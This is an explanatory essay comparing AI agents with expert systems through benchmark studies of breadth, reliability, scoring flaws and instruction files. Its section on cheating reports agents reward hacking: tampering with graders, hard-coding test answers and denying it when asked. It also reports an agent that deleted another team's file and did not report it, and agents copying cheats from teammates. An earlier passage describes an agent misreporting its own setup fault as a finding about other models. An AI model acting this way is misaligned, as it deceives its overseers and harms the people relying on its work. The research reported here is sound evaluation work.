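AI companies have begun to publish results from work their own staff gave to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers its researchers' use of coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models.

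Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared popular forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google. One method uses a model's combined score on many benchmarks to estimate its METR time horizon. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times the horizon that OpenAI observed for the matching model and 41 times the horizon that Google observed. For the best models of 1 September 2026, the method gave 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's agents reached 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

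This is stronger evidence against the forecasts than against METR's measurements. METR's November figure of 27 hours was for 50 per cent success, so the horizon at 80 per cent would presumably have been much shorter than 26.7 hours. Naam also discusses objections, including that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead.

If OpenAI's figures describe similar agents, they also suggest that the type of work affected success more than the length of the task. Success fell only from 80 per cent on tasks of 12 minutes to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, which are 10 to 20 times as long. But agents succeeded at 79 per cent of one kind of task and 25 per cent of another.

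### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers far more types of work than METR's tasks. Its 240 projects span 23 categories, such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Most came from freelancers who sold the researchers samples of past work. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours.

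An agent receives the same brief and files as the professional. Human judges then compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. The index's main figure, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

| Results published | Agent's model | Automation rate | Projects (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
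| October 2025 | Best at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% | about 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% | about 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last three results come from Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The rise is far too large to be luck, because with 240 projects, chance might move the latest figure by about six percentage points either way.

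However, the improvement did not come from the models alone. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, by the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, explains that the mid-2026 agents also had better harnesses. They could operate more than 30 professional applications and had up to 24 hours and a budget of $50 or $150 for each project. A second agent criticised each draft, and the first revised it. A buyer who gets the same harness benefits whether the model or the harness improved, but the table does not show how much the models improved on their own. Some of the human work that Franco describes as "relocated" may also have gone into the harness.

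Human judges remain necessary because an automated judge was too generous. The Center for AI Safety adjusted the automated judge until it matched people's ratings of earlier agents, then used it on two newer models. It approved 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the rates from human judges. In one bathroom redesign project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, and a judge had to open the 3D file to see that the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen.

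Mazeika and colleagues report that their human judges agreed more than 94 per cent of the time. Almost all the work was failing at that point, so judges could have agreed that often by chance. Two judges who each approved a random 2.5 per cent of projects would agree about 95 per cent of the time, but only 52 per cent if they each approved a random 41.3 per cent. Agreement on the newest results would therefore be a much better test of the judging.

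The index also leaves out work that was hard to turn into a standard test, including projects that required physical labour or dealings with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. For the projects it includes, the brief and files contain enough information to finish the job. Similarly, in the trials of MYCIN and INTERNIST-1, somebody had examined the patient and written up the findings before the program began. An agent in an ordinary company may first have to find out what the customer wants and where the relevant files are.

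Even on these terms, Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional standard on 141 of the 240 projects. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the mid-2026 results by how long each project had taken a professional, success did not fall as the projects got longer, so a client could not avoid the failures by giving it only short jobs. The models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours. The Center concluded that METR's method does not suit this range of work.

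### Which of the old problems learning solves

Learning clearly helps with breadth. An expert system needed a new knowledge base for each field, whereas a single model can attempt all 23 categories of Mazeika and colleagues' Remote Labor Index without separate hand-written rules for each. King makes a similar comparison in science, where learned models now allow far more general systems than Adam, a robot built to study yeast genes with hand-coded logic. King thinks the main remaining problem is to integrate learning with logic, experiments and formal scientific records, so part of the older approach would survive.

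Learning also removes much of the work of encoding everyday knowledge by hand, which defeated Cyc. A model is trained on enough text about patients to list reasons why one might lie to a doctor, without anyone entering the concept of communication. Developers can also improve a model without checking how each new fact interacts with 6,200 hand-written rules, which made XCON so difficult to change.

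Learning does not supply knowledge that only one organisation has, such as the boiler firm's latest guarantee terms. The Remote Labor Index cannot measure this problem, because its briefs already include what the agent needs.

Agents may also fail to recognise their own limits, as MYCIN did with cholera. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested agents on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. In one experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models, it allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Unlike MYCIN, the agent could read its own results, but it still missed the fault in its setup. The Center for AI Safety likewise found that agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work, so it added the critic.

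The best agents in Epoch's test met 65 per cent of the requirements that staff would have had to meet. Hong and her co-authors still counted every task as failed, because a person would have had to find and correct the mistakes. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of these newer models met the employee standard.

However, Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks once agents can do them makes the remaining test harder and hides some of the progress. The INTERNIST-1 team introduced the opposite bias by rejecting cases its program could not solve.

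Evaluators also lose a useful kind of evidence when a system learns its abilities instead of following hand-written rules. McCarthy could predict MYCIN's cholera mistake from the list of things the program represented. If Cheng is right that no readable set of rules captures a model's most valuable abilities, evaluators have no such list and must rely more on tests.

The effect on users is the least certain. Users' rejection ended some of the systems in Gill's survey. Agents that accept ordinary language should be easier to use than a program with 50 typed questions, but neither time horizons nor the Remote Labor Index measures whether people still use an agent after a year or how much time staff spend checking its work.

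### From a trend to a single system

A rising average is good evidence that later agents will do more kinds of work, but a buyer has to choose a particular agent for a particular job. Suppose a company replaces an agent that completes 50 of the index's projects with one that completes 99. The new agent might complete all of the original 50 and 49 more. Or it might complete 79 new ones but fail at 30 of the original 50. The average would be the same in both cases, but in the second, the company would be worse off if it relied on the agent for one of those 30.

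The size of the improvement is also hard to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure has equal steps, as a thermometer does. On the Remote Labor Index, the success rate rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent, while the failure rate fell by about 40 per cent, from 97.5 to 58.7. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first suits a forecast of how quickly agents are improving, while the second is closer to what matters to a client whose project might fail.

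Expert systems also improved, but a company like DEC had to pay for each improvement to its own system. With agents, the model's developer does most of the work and customers share the cost, so the old forecast of ever-growing upkeep is less likely to apply to general knowledge. The boiler firm cannot infer from this how often an agent will misread a guarantee.

The firm could find out more from its own records. If it chose 20 past calls at random and the agent handled all of them correctly, it could be 95 per cent confident that the agent would handle at least 86 per cent of similar calls correctly. The firm would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model or the firm changed its guarantee.

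## Benchmark experiments on agents: changed conditions, repeated runs and faulty scoring

If the boiler firm tested an agent on 20 past calls, it would get a single success rate. That rate would not show whether the agent could handle the same calls worded differently, or whether it would succeed again if the test were repeated. The rate would also depend on who marked the answers. Researchers have run experiments on each of these problems. Some of the faults they found resemble the brittleness of expert systems, and others have no counterpart in those systems.

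### Changing the words, the tools and the data

In *Hell or High Water*, an early experiment, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested what agents did when a tool stopped working. They wrote software that turned existing database exercises into 830 questions and 4,450 small programs, called functions, for answering them. Each question had at least two solutions with no functions in common. One used a single function, and another used a chain of two or more. At the boiler firm, for example, an agent could look up the date a guarantee expires, or work it out from the purchase date and the length of the guarantee. When an agent called its first function, the test software could disable that function and leave the other solution available.

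Every model lost accuracy when a function failed, including the larger models, which answered more questions correctly. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, often did not try the other route, even though no question needed more than three steps. In some runs Wang and colleagues disabled every solution, and some models kept trying until they ran out of turns instead of reporting that no answer was available.

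Those models are now several generations old. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton (2026) used two benchmarks to test 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds.

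The team changed one condition at a time. It had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task. It renamed the fields in the agents' tools and altered the format of dates and replies. It also made tools fail at random with 20 per cent probability. For each change, the team divided the agent's new success rate by its normal one. An agent that normally completed 80 of 100 tasks, and 72 after rewording, would score 0.9.

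Most models' performance fell little or not at all when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording still hurt many of them, although the newest models generally did somewhat better than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues found this difference between rewording and the other changes counterintuitive, since a broken tool seems a more serious problem than different wording.

The good result on broken tools doesn't prove that agents have overcome the weakness Wang and colleagues found, because a random fault often disappears when the agent tries again. If each call fails independently 20 per cent of the time, three calls in a row will all fail less than 1 per cent of the time. A function that Wang's software had disabled never came back, so the agent needed a new plan. Newer models may be much better at replanning too, but random faults are a poor test of that ability.

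The ratio can also hide changes in individual results. An agent that completed 80 tasks before rewording and a different 80 afterwards would score a perfect 1.0.

Agents that can cope with new formats are an advance on expert systems. INTERNIST-1 accepted findings only in its own vocabulary. Sensitivity to wording differs from brittleness in McCarthy's sense, because the task is still within the agent's scope and the agent has the knowledge to do it. It is closer to the problem with SHRDLU, whose famous conversation followed a script. An evaluator can easily test for this sensitivity by having someone outside the vendor's team rewrite the requests.

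### The same model in another harness

An agent's results also depend on its harness. The clearest measurements of this effect come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The benchmark measures whether they finish and how many actions they need.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares one model in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model could carry forward only what it wrote in its notes. The other harness used features OpenAI had designed for the model, which preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

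| Reasoning effort | Score in standard harness | Score with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent with no change to the model. At maximum effort, the run cost about $26,000 with the standard harness and about $17,000 with the adapted one. GPT-6.2 Astra also improved, from 70.3 per cent in the standard harness to 100 per cent in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. Strands Agents, which makes its own harness, reports a larger jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent.

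GPT-6 Astra could work out many of the games, but it scored lower in the standard harness, which discarded much of its reasoning between moves. Anyone who saw only that score might have concluded that the model could not work them out. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, because the standard harness compares models on equal terms and the other shows what a model can do with the support its developer built for it. A buyer needs a third score, from the harness the buyer will use, because a vendor's demonstration in a carefully adapted harness may be a poor guide to how the same model performs when connected to the buyer's own software.

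Expert systems had no close equivalent of this fault, because the engine kept each answer and conclusion until the case was over and so did not lose its place halfway through. Buyers of an expert system shell did get less than the demonstration had shown them, but the missing part was the knowledge base.

ARC-AGI-3 also provides strong evidence that the best agents are not brittle in the way expert systems were. With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. It worked out the games as it played, without hand-written rules. ARC Prize adds that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world, because they have fixed mechanics and definite goals. A customer, unlike a game, may respond differently to the same action each time.

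### Succeeding every time

A firm that uses an agent to handle repair requests wants it to succeed on every similar call. Researchers therefore measure the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, written pass^*k*. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, this chance is *p*ᵏ. When *p* is 90 per cent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent.

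For a whole benchmark, researchers calculate the chance that an agent succeeds on every run of each task, then average the results across tasks. Agents with the same average success rate can get very different results. Suppose agent A succeeds 90 per cent of the time on every task. Its chance of eight successes in eight runs is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. Agent B always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80 per cent of the time on the others, where its chance of eight successes is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. Its overall figure is the average of 100 and 17, or about 58 per cent. Agent C always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, so its overall figure is 90 per cent.

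| Agent | Average success | Succeeds in all eight runs | Succeeds in at least one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90% on every task | 90% | 43% | over 99.9% |
| B: 100% on half, 80% on half | 90% | 58% | over 99.9% |
| C: 100% on nine tenths, 0% on one tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The last column describes a demonstration in which the makers can try several times and show the best result. There, A and B look almost perfect and C looks worst. But a firm that depends on an agent every day will care more about the second-to-last column, where C is far ahead.

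C is not the best choice for every purpose. Its failures are predictable, but running it again would never correct one. If the firm ran A twice, both attempts would fail only 1 per cent of the time, and exactly one would fail another 18 per cent of the time. When A made a mistake, the firm would therefore usually see two different results and could ask a person to check. This works only if the task is safe to repeat, since an agent run twice could, for example, book the same repair twice.

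To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times. They converted the success rate *p* on each task into a score of (2*p* − 1)² and averaged the scores. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. If the scores were calculated from the agents' true success rates, A would score 0.64, B 0.68 and C 1.

The researchers minimized variation in the models' output where the settings allowed it, but consistency was still only modest. Agents that could do a task often failed it on some runs, and the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. The amount of computing they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

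Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and therefore vary more between runs. The scoring may also contribute to this result, because a weak model that fails the same tasks every time counts as consistent.

The team combined consistency, resistance to changed conditions and the accuracy of the agents' confidence into one reliability score. Over 24 months of model releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while success rates rose much faster. The weighting of the three components is a matter of judgment, and the team ran each benchmark with only one harness. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The results are therefore better evidence that success rates and reliability can improve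 at different speeds than that the latest agents are still unreliable.

Five runs are also too few to measure an agent's reliability on a single task precisely. An agent that succeeds all five times could still have a true success rate as low as 55 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that it succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time on one critical task, a firm would need 299 successes in a row. That is feasible if a computer can run and check the task, but very expensive if a specialist has to judge each result.

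This kind of inconsistency is new. A rule-based program normally gives the same advice whenever a user enters the same answers, so an engineer could reproduce a mistake, change the rule behind it and confirm the repair by running the case again. With agent A, a single rerun would prove almost nothing. If somebody changed the agent's instructions after one failure, the next run would succeed nine times out of ten even if the change had no effect. An engineer would need repeated runs before and after the change to tell whether it worked.

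### Whether an agent can tell when it has failed

An unreliable agent would be easier to use if it could identify its own doubtful answers. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task and checked the ratings in two ways.

They measured calibration, which is good if an agent succeeds at about 80 per cent of the tasks it rates at 80 per cent confidence. They also measured discrimination, or how often an agent gives a higher rating to a task it completed than to one it failed. An agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks and always rates its confidence at 90 per cent has perfect calibration, but its ratings don't help identify the failures.

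Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. A firm could therefore estimate how many of an agent's answers were likely to be wrong without knowing which ones to check.

This fault closely matches brittleness, since MYCIN also could not recognise cases beyond its limits. Agents can handle a much wider range of cases than MYCIN, so they reach their limits less often, but when they do, the user may still get no useful warning.

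Unreliability matters less when a person checks an agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this is why programmers have widely adopted coding assistants despite their uneven reliability. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a good coding assistant but unacceptable if it issues refunds without review.

### When the answer key is wrong

All of these measurements depend on the benchmark scoring the agents' work correctly. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, warn that an agent may appear to fail because of an ambiguous task or a broken harness rather than a lack of ability.

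τ-bench had this problem on a large scale. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answers in the key or unclear instructions, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 for their main results, and then compared these with results on the full set. Every agent's success rate was higher on the corrected set. The agents' confidence ratings also looked more accurate, because an agent that had correctly solved a task and was sure of it no longer counted as overconfident. Consistency did not improve reliably, however, so bad tasks cannot explain why agents succeed on one run and fail on the next.

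SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, had similar problems. It gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project and the project's code from before the bug was fixed. The agent writes a patch, or proposed code change, and succeeds if the patched program passes automated tests that the agent has not seen. OpenAI found that some tests rejected correct fixes and others failed because of how the computer was set up. Some bug reports could also reasonably be read in several ways, but the tests accepted only one.

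In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. It has since stopped using that version too, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Part of the problem is that, as OpenAI explains, a developer writes a test to check one particular change, which makes it a poor standard for judging other solutions. For example, a test might require the developer's exact wording for an error message when the bug report never mentioned that wording.

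Trials of expert systems also had scoring faults. In the 1979 trial of MYCIN, judges sometimes rejected a prescription identical to their own. Such mistakes lower the scores of good systems and can understate how much better they are than poor ones. These errors come from the test, not from the system's brittleness.

### Code that passes the tests but is not good enough

Scoring can also be too lenient. Automatic tests check whether a program behaves correctly in certain situations, but a project's maintainers may reject passing code because it is badly written or breaks something the tests do not cover. METR (2026) measured how often this happened on SWE-bench Verified.

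METR paid four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches that five AI models had written for those projects. Maintainers decide which changes enter a program. Of the AI patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or a machine had written each patch.

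The maintainers approved only 68 per cent of the human patches, so even work good enough for the real project often failed this review. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68 per cent. If maintainers approved 34 per cent of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50 per cent.

On this adjusted scale, approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below test pass rates. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have entered the main program. Without the adjustment based on human patches, the gap was 35 points, but part of that came from the reviewers' strictness rather than the agents' work.

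Some rejected patches did not fix the reported bug, and some broke other code. Others were rejected mainly for quality, such as long-winded code or code that didn't follow the project's conventions. Quality problems matter less if an agent can revise its work. METR gave each agent one attempt, whereas human developers usually get comments and try again. METR also thought that better instructions could solve many of the problems.

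The reviewers also could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they might have recognised some of the old human patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figure of one half should not be applied to current agents. METR found some evidence that approval rates were rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the leading model of each period.

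XCON's diagrams of incomplete orders had almost the same problem in 1980. They were correct but did not help the factory. In both cases, the test covered only part of what users needed. This differs from brittleness, because the work was routine and within the system's scope. An evaluator can find such faults by asking the people who will receive the work to judge it.

### When an agent cheats

An agent can also pass without doing the work by exploiting a weakness in the scoring. Researchers call this reward hacking. The agent might alter the program that marks its answers, or write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. Agents can do this because their tools often let them read and change files, run programs or search the web.

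The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety company Gray Swan, gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train models on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

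| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates are imprecise. According to Faisal, the true figure for Claude Opus 5.5 could be between 1.2 and 7.8 per cent, so its rank among the best models is uncertain. But the gap between the top and the bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance. Some newer models cheated less than earlier ones from the same developer, as Claude Opus 5.5 did compared with Claude Opus 5, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to detect cheating, and an agent may cheat more or less often in a firm's daily work. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

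Cheating affects the other measurements in this section. Repeated runs will not expose an agent that uses the same shortcut every time, because it will pass all eight runs. Asking the agent whether it cheated may not help either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

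Evaluators therefore need to examine what the agent did as well as its final answer. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, built a tool that searches the records of past evaluations for signs of cheating. One form is "solution contamination", which NIST, CAISI's parent agency, defines as using information beyond what the test's designers intended and what would be available in real work. For instance, an agent fixing an old bug might find the published fix online. People confirmed each successful case of cheating that CAISI reported, but the tool may have missed others.

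In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants shortcuts in a benchmark of programming tasks. Because the evaluator knows where each shortcut is, software can detect whether an agent used it. This avoids relying on another AI model to judge the records, but it cannot catch an agent that finds a shortcut nobody planted.

Developers sometimes cheat too. Researchers at DebugML found widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark. They used Meerkat, an auditing tool they built to compare large numbers of records, because some patterns are invisible in any single record. The people who built expert systems could also improve a result by choosing or preparing the cases. Cheating by the system itself is new. MYCIN could only apply its rules to the answers a user typed, so it had no way to find or change the judges' scores.

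Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see their teammates' submissions in a shared record. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy.

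Vaid then showed a teammate's cheat to agents that rarely cheated when working alone. If the record marked the cheat as accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Most copied it even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. When later given a different problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen only an empty record.

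In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Testing one agent alone could greatly underestimate cheating in a team, so a firm that uses several agents would need to test them together. Rejecting bad work may not be enough if the other agents can still read it.

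## Experiments on what agents must be told and kept up to date on

Agents can pick up cheating from text that other agents have written. Companies rely on the same sensitivity to text when they give an agent written instructions, such as the boiler firm's guarantee terms. Expert systems also depended on written knowledge, which was slow to collect and expensive to maintain. If agents need a lot of it too, both problems could return, even though the knowledge would be written in plain language instead of if-then rules.

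### How written knowledge reaches an agent

Programmers often keep an instruction file for agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in a project's repository (the folder that holds its code and history). The file typically contains test commands, coding conventions and an overview of the project, and the harness adds all of it to the model's input in every session. Developers write some of these files themselves and have an agent generate others. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 public repositories contain one.

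A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. In *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026) explain that the model first receives only a short description of each skill and loads the full text when a task needs it. A large library therefore need not fill every input. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skills in public collections, including some duplicates, compared with 37,000 in January 2026. The average skill scored only 6.2 out of 12 on their quality scale.

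A stored lesson is a note that a person or an agent writes after a failure so that later sessions can avoid repeating it. The model reads these notes but not the harness code, which controls what tools and reminders the model gets. The programmer Armin Ronacher, quoted in Willison's *Agent design is still hard* (2025), found that models differed too much for ready-made agent libraries to work well, and he advised teams to write their own harness code.

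### Instruction files for code

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether instruction files help agents. They gave four agents 438 programming tasks. Of these, 300 came from popular projects that had no instruction file, and 138 came from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. Each agent worked without a file, with a model-generated file, and, where one existed, with the developers' file.

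| Instruction file | Average change in success rate | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, popular projects | −0.5 points | +20% |
| Model-written, lesser-known projects | −2 points | +23% |
| Developer-written, lesser-known projects | +2.4 points | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant. But success was about four points higher with the developers' files than with the model-written ones, a difference just large enough to be significant.

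The agents did act on the files. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. With a file they also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the extra cost. But the project overviews did not help them find the right part of the code sooner.

A smaller experiment suggests why. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran two agents on up to 17 tasks from three projects, for 288 runs in all. Claude Code succeeded in 53 per cent of runs without a context file and 56 per cent with one. Codex succeeded in 59 per cent without and 57 per cent with. Khatri examined the runs that narrowly failed and found that the agents had lacked skill, not information. In one, the agent had built an entire optimisation step, but it contained a bug. With so few tasks, the experiment would have missed even a 30-point improvement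 about four times in ten, so its result is credible mainly because it matches that of the larger study.

An agent working on code can read the code, so much of an instruction file repeats what the agent could find out itself. The files are more useful for facts that take a long time to discover. In one of Khatri's projects, the instruction file included a warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and the work took 23 per cent less time. The comparison covered only five tasks, and Codex showed no such saving.

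### Skills for specialist work

Skills produced much larger gains in Li and colleagues' experiment. They tested 18 model and harness combinations on 87 tasks in areas such as finance, natural science and cybersecurity. Each combination attempted every task three times without skills and three times with curated skills, which contributors wrote or took from public collections. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. The gain was 29 percentage points in natural science but only 12 in software engineering, where models' training already covers more of the usual procedures.

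In one task, the agent had to use river flow records to find places at risk of flooding. US government hydrologists have a standard statistical method for this, which the skill described. Agents without the skill improvised and succeeded in 1.9 per cent of runs, compared with 68.5 per cent for agents that had it. The method is public, so it may well have been in the models' training data, but they rarely applied it without written instructions to use it.

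The average gain would be smaller on ordinary work, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the skills came from the top quarter by quality. The result shows how much good instructions can help when a task needs them, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

Li and colleagues also had three of the agents write their own skills before attempting the tasks.

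| Agent | No skills | Curated skills | Agent's own skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

Bad instructions from models were only part of the problem. In 10 of 12 runs that the team examined, the agent never opened the skills. In another case, writing the skill used up the session before the agent had finished the task. Some of the skills were wrong. In one, the model wrote that a 3D scan used millimetres and added a conversion, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. That example is disputable, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the scoring to accept the millimetre reading as well.

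Agents may get better at this. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) is one of several attempts to have agents improve their skills step by step. Its scores are not comparable with those of two earlier methods because the benchmark's tasks have changed since those methods were tested.

Curated skills also made agents do worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, sometimes because a skill prescribed an elaborate procedure where a simple one would have worked. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) looked for such losses in nearly 6,000 runs on office tasks and found that the best skills beat the others mainly by causing fewer failures on tasks the agent could already do, not by solving more new ones. Anyone who adds a skill therefore needs to retest the agent on old tasks, as DEC's engineers had to retest XCON after adding a rule.

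The knowledge acquisition bottleneck returns in a milder form for specialist work. Someone who knows the right method still has to supply it, but the instructions in a typical skill are only about 1,200 tokens (roughly 900 words), and nobody has to translate them into rules.

### Instructions that go out of date

Written instructions become outdated when the work changes and nobody revises them. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study by Treude and Baltes, who ran an automatic checker on 356 repositories. In 23 per cent of them, the instruction files referred to parts of the code that no longer existed. The checker could only find outdated names, so it would have missed instructions to follow a convention that the team had dropped.

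A stale line can cause harm when the agent does not notice that the code has changed. *Codified Context* (2026), an account of one large software project, describes a document on combat that still referred to an old way of storing statistics. The agent based its damage calculations on the old system. Its code looked correct, and only testing revealed the mistake. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same kind of failure.

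Instructions can also contradict each other. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), a catalogue of common mistakes, quotes a warning from Anthropic's documentation that Claude may pick arbitrarily between two conflicting rules. The paper also describes files that an agent generated at the start of a project and nobody revised afterwards.

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) connect these problems to expert systems. They want agents to keep lessons from their failures, but they point out that rule bases were an earlier attempt to do this. Even when experts wrote the rules, they became inconsistent, interacted unpredictably and grew hard to maintain. Agents could make this worse, because they can produce lessons faster than people can check them.

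Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a lesson to double the time a program waits for a slow web service. Once someone fixes the service, the lesson only causes delay, and it would do damage if another team copied it into a system that has to respond quickly. They propose that each lesson should have an owner, a stated scope, the evidence behind it and conditions for reviewing it. They give no measurements of how fast lessons become inconsistent, so their argument rests on the history of expert systems and on the similarity between lessons and rules.

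That likeness is only partial. An inference engine applied any rule whose conditions matched, whether or not doing so made sense. A model given the instruction "wait twice as long, because the service is slow" may infer that the advice no longer applies to a fast service. It can do this only if someone has written down the reason, and MYCIN's rules usually left the reason out. Plain text is also much easier to edit than 6,200 interacting rules.

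Software can do part of the upkeep as well. *Codified Context* describes a program that compares recent code changes with the project's documents. If the code has changed and the matching document has not, the program warns the agent at the start of its next session. This works because the program has code to compare against. When a manager at the boiler firm shortens the guarantee and tells only the telephone staff, no program can detect that the agent's instructions are wrong.

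Plain language can also make conflicts between instructions harder to find than conflicts between XCON's rules, because an agent that chooses arbitrarily between two instructions may follow one today and the other tomorrow.

### Agents that extend their own code

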